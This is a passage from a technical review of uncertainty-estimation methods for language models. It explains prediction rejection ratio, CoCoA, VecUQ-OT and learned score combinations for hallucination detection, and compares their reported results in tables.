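The oracle always rejects the worst remaining answer. A perfect ordering has a PRR of 1, a random one has 0 on average, and one that is worse than random has a negative PRR. Vashurin and colleagues stop the curve at 50% rejection because rejecting almost everything is impractical.

Suppose four answers have qualities of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and a score ranks the answer with quality 0.6 as the most uncertain and the worthless one as the next. The average quality of the remaining answers is:

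| Share rejected | Score | Oracle | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area between the score's curve and the random-rejection curve is 0.0375, and the area between the oracle's curve and the random-rejection curve is 0.0875. The PRR is the ratio of these areas, 0.43. The order of the two best answers makes no difference, because the system never rejects either of them.

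### CoCoA

CoCoA combines the model's confidence in an answer with that answer's agreement with other samples. If $y$ is the answer, $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the samples and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, the score is

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y) = u(y) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y, y_i)\big)$$

The first factor is an uncertainty score from token probabilities, such as $-\log p(y)$. The second is the answer's average dissimilarity from the samples. A separate model, trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, computes the similarity score $s$.

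The argument for CoCoA comes from minimum Bayes risk, a rule that translation systems use to choose an output. This rule scores an answer by its expected loss against other answers drawn from the model. If the loss is 1 whenever two texts differ, the expected loss is $1 - p(y)$. If the loss is $1 - s$, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity. Vashurin and colleagues multiply this second loss by $u(y)$. Because $u(y)$ doesn't depend on the sampled answers, it factors out of the average, which gives the formula above.

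This shows that the product is an expected loss, but it doesn't show that the product is the right one. A loss of $u(y) + 1 - s$ would produce a sum in exactly the same way. The case for multiplying is therefore empirical. Vashurin and colleagues tried the sum and found that it did worse, but their formula adds the two terms without putting them on a common scale. These invented answers show why that matters:

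| Answer | $-\log p$ | Average dissimilarity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with the same meaning in every sample | 8 | 0.05 | 8.05 | 0.4 |
| Short, with a different meaning in most samples | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Short and wrong, repeated in every sample | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The sum ranks the long answer as the most uncertain, mainly because of its length. The product avoids this because its ranking doesn't depend on the units of either factor. A sum of standardized scores might avoid it too. Neither rule catches the repeated mistake. The product is zero whenever all samples match the answer, even if the answer's token probabilities are low.

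Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the PRRs for LLaMA 3.1 8B, averaged over the datasets for each task:

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of samples with the same meaning | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
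| P(True), the model's own judgement | −0.064 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

CoCoA beat both of its factors for every combination of model, task and token-probability score. Average dissimilarity was almost useless by itself for summaries, but combining it with sequence probability still worked better than sequence probability alone. The residual in SIRC behaved similarly. The poor results for P(True) may not apply to chat models, because the models tested were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

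Sampling several answers takes a lot of computation, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may be too slow where speed is critical. CoCoA Light trains a small network to predict the average dissimilarity from the language model's internal features, so it needs no extra samples once trained. Training requires sampled answers but no known correct answers, and CoCoA Light kept most of CoCoA's gain.

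CoCoA leads in these averages but not on every dataset. In later tests by Kotelevskii and colleagues, average dissimilarity alone had a PRR of 0.391 for LLaMA on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, while the best version of CoCoA had 0.367.

### Transport ranks on text

Kotelevskii and colleagues also applied VecUQ-OT to answers from the same three families of model. Its score vector includes the CoCoA scores, so it combines scores that are already combinations. Averaged over the three models, the PRRs were:

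| Dataset | Sequence probability | CoCoA with sequence probability | VecUQ-OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.617 | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| WMT19 (German to English) | 0.454 | 0.594 | 0.624 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Average | 0.528 | 0.584 | 0.594 |

VecUQ-OT's overall gain of 0.010 over the best version of CoCoA comes entirely from translation, where it improved on CoCoA by 0.030. It was marginally worse on the other two datasets.

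An appendix covers seven datasets, including a second translation set. VecUQ-OT averaged between 0.478 and 0.506, depending on the model, compared with 0.464 to 0.491 for the best version of CoCoA. Translation scores again improved for every model. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, VecUQ-OT beat CoCoA with sequence probability by about 0.045 on average. Part of that gain came from using a different token-probability score, since CoCoA with mean token entropy nearly matched VecUQ-OT for Falcon and beat it for LLaMA, by 0.433 to 0.409.

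These differences are small, and the text results don't include estimates of variation between runs. The comparison with a plain average is again missing, so the gain on translation can't be attributed to optimal transport specifically.

### Why multiple choice might be different

On MMLU, plain sequence probability beat VecUQ-OT for all three models. The gap was largest for LLaMA (0.516 versus 0.481) and only about 0.005 for the other two. Sequence probability also beat every version of CoCoA.

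Neither paper tests why, but one plausible explanation is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so it has only one wording. Its sequence probability is therefore the probability the model gives to that choice, like MSP for a classifier. If the model's probabilities are good, the earlier theorem about expected loss implies that no other ordering does better on average.

Sampling then gives only a noisy estimate of a probability the system already has. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.7, the share of Bs among ten samples typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.14. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that, for short answers in general, samples are often duplicates and the resulting scores vary considerably between runs. A model trained to compare the meanings of sentences may also have little information to use when it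 compares "B" with "C".

The results partly fit this explanation. If all answers have the same length, perplexity and sequence probability order them identically. Their PRRs on MMLU were equal for Mistral (0.478) and Falcon (0.548). For LLaMA, the PRRs were 0.469 and 0.516, so its answers probably weren't all single tokens of the same form, and something else may have contributed to the largest gap.

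### Models behind an interface

Many users can reach a language model only through a company's interface, which may not return token probabilities. They can still ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* points out that such methods assume consistent answers reflect confidence.

Chen and Mueller (2024) add the model's assessment of its own answer, which can be obtained from text alone. Their BSDetector takes a weighted average of this assessment and the agreement between samples. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for scoring language-model answers, uses a version of this combination by default. Vashurin and colleagues object that the combination relies on the model's ability to judge itself and requires someone to choose a weight.

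Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use labelled answers to tune the weights in a weighted average of scores. They found that the ranking of individual scores depended on the dataset and the language model, which makes a fixed choice risky.

### Learning the combination from labelled answers

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) report the most detailed test of learned combinations in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They tested four API models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) on short questions, programming problems and long answers about rivers and mushrooms. They split each long answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, and scored every claim.

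They trained four kinds of rule to predict which answers were wrong: logistic regression, a constrained weighted average, random forests and gradient boosting. Logistic regression here orders answers by a weighted sum of their scores, with weights learned from labelled failures. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees.

The best learned rule had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test data, which favours the single score. But the learned rule was also the best of four on the test data, which partly offsets that advantage.

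The gains were moderate. For programming, the AUROC rose by 0.01 or 0.02. On short questions it rose by 0.031 on average, although the size of the gain depended on which scores were available. These are averages over the four models and five sets of short questions:

| Scores available | Best single score | Best learned combination |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 |
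| Scores that need only text | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 |

Combining token-probability scores from a single answer barely helped. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this is because the scores are too similar. Combining scores that need only text helped more, and the learned rule beat the best single score of this kind in 19 of 20 cases.

On average, the combination of text-only scores did about as well as the best single score with full access, and 0.032 worse than the combination of all scores. These averages don't support Chauhan and colleagues' conclusion that text-only combinations are nearly as effective as full ones. A user without token probabilities gains from combining scores but still does worse than one who can combine them all. Individual differences of about 0.01 are less reliable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one dataset, the best text-only score has a higher AUROC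 (0.828) than the best score overall (0.818), which can't happen if both figures come from the same data.

CoCoA was never the best single score in the tests on short questions and programming. Its lead on small base models may therefore not carry over to larger models, although Chauhan and colleagues used a different measure as well as different models.

Logistic regression was the most dependable rule, and often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers to approach its best performance. Chauhan and colleagues note that Bakman and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear combinations brought gains with as few as 100 examples. Random forests sometimes did better with more labels. On one set of mathematics problems, they reached an AUROC of 0.90 for both Gemini models, while the constrained average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86. On long answers, gradient boosting sometimes got worse with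 more data.

A labelled sample could instead be used to pick the best single score, as it could have been for SABRE on tissue images. Chauhan and colleagues argue that, given such a sample, learning a combination takes negligible extra effort. Their results support learning a combination better than SABRE's did, because the learned rules usually beat even a single score chosen with the test data.

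Learning a rule to combine the scores also produces probabilities of correctness, which a system can weigh against how harmful an error would be. In 29 of 32 cases, the best learned rule had a lower calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed correctness) than any single score. Its calibration error never exceeded 0.06.

### Whether learned weights transfer

Chauhan and colleagues tested transfer by training a rule on one dataset and applying it to a related one, using answers from the same language model. For example, they trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, or trained on claims about rivers and tested on claims about mushrooms. The transferred rule beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and did worse in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a rule trained on the target dataset, and in 13 tests it was no lower.

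These transfers were fairly easy because the questions about rivers and mushrooms followed the same template, and both sets of programming problems came from the same benchmark. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test a rule trained on mathematics and applied to factual questions, or one trained on GPT-4o's answers and applied to Gemini's. They expect performance could fall much further in both cases.

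In their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best token-probability score from a single answer had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule trained on GPT-4o's answers could therefore work poorly after a switch to Gemini, because it might put a large weight on a score that is barely better than chance for that model.
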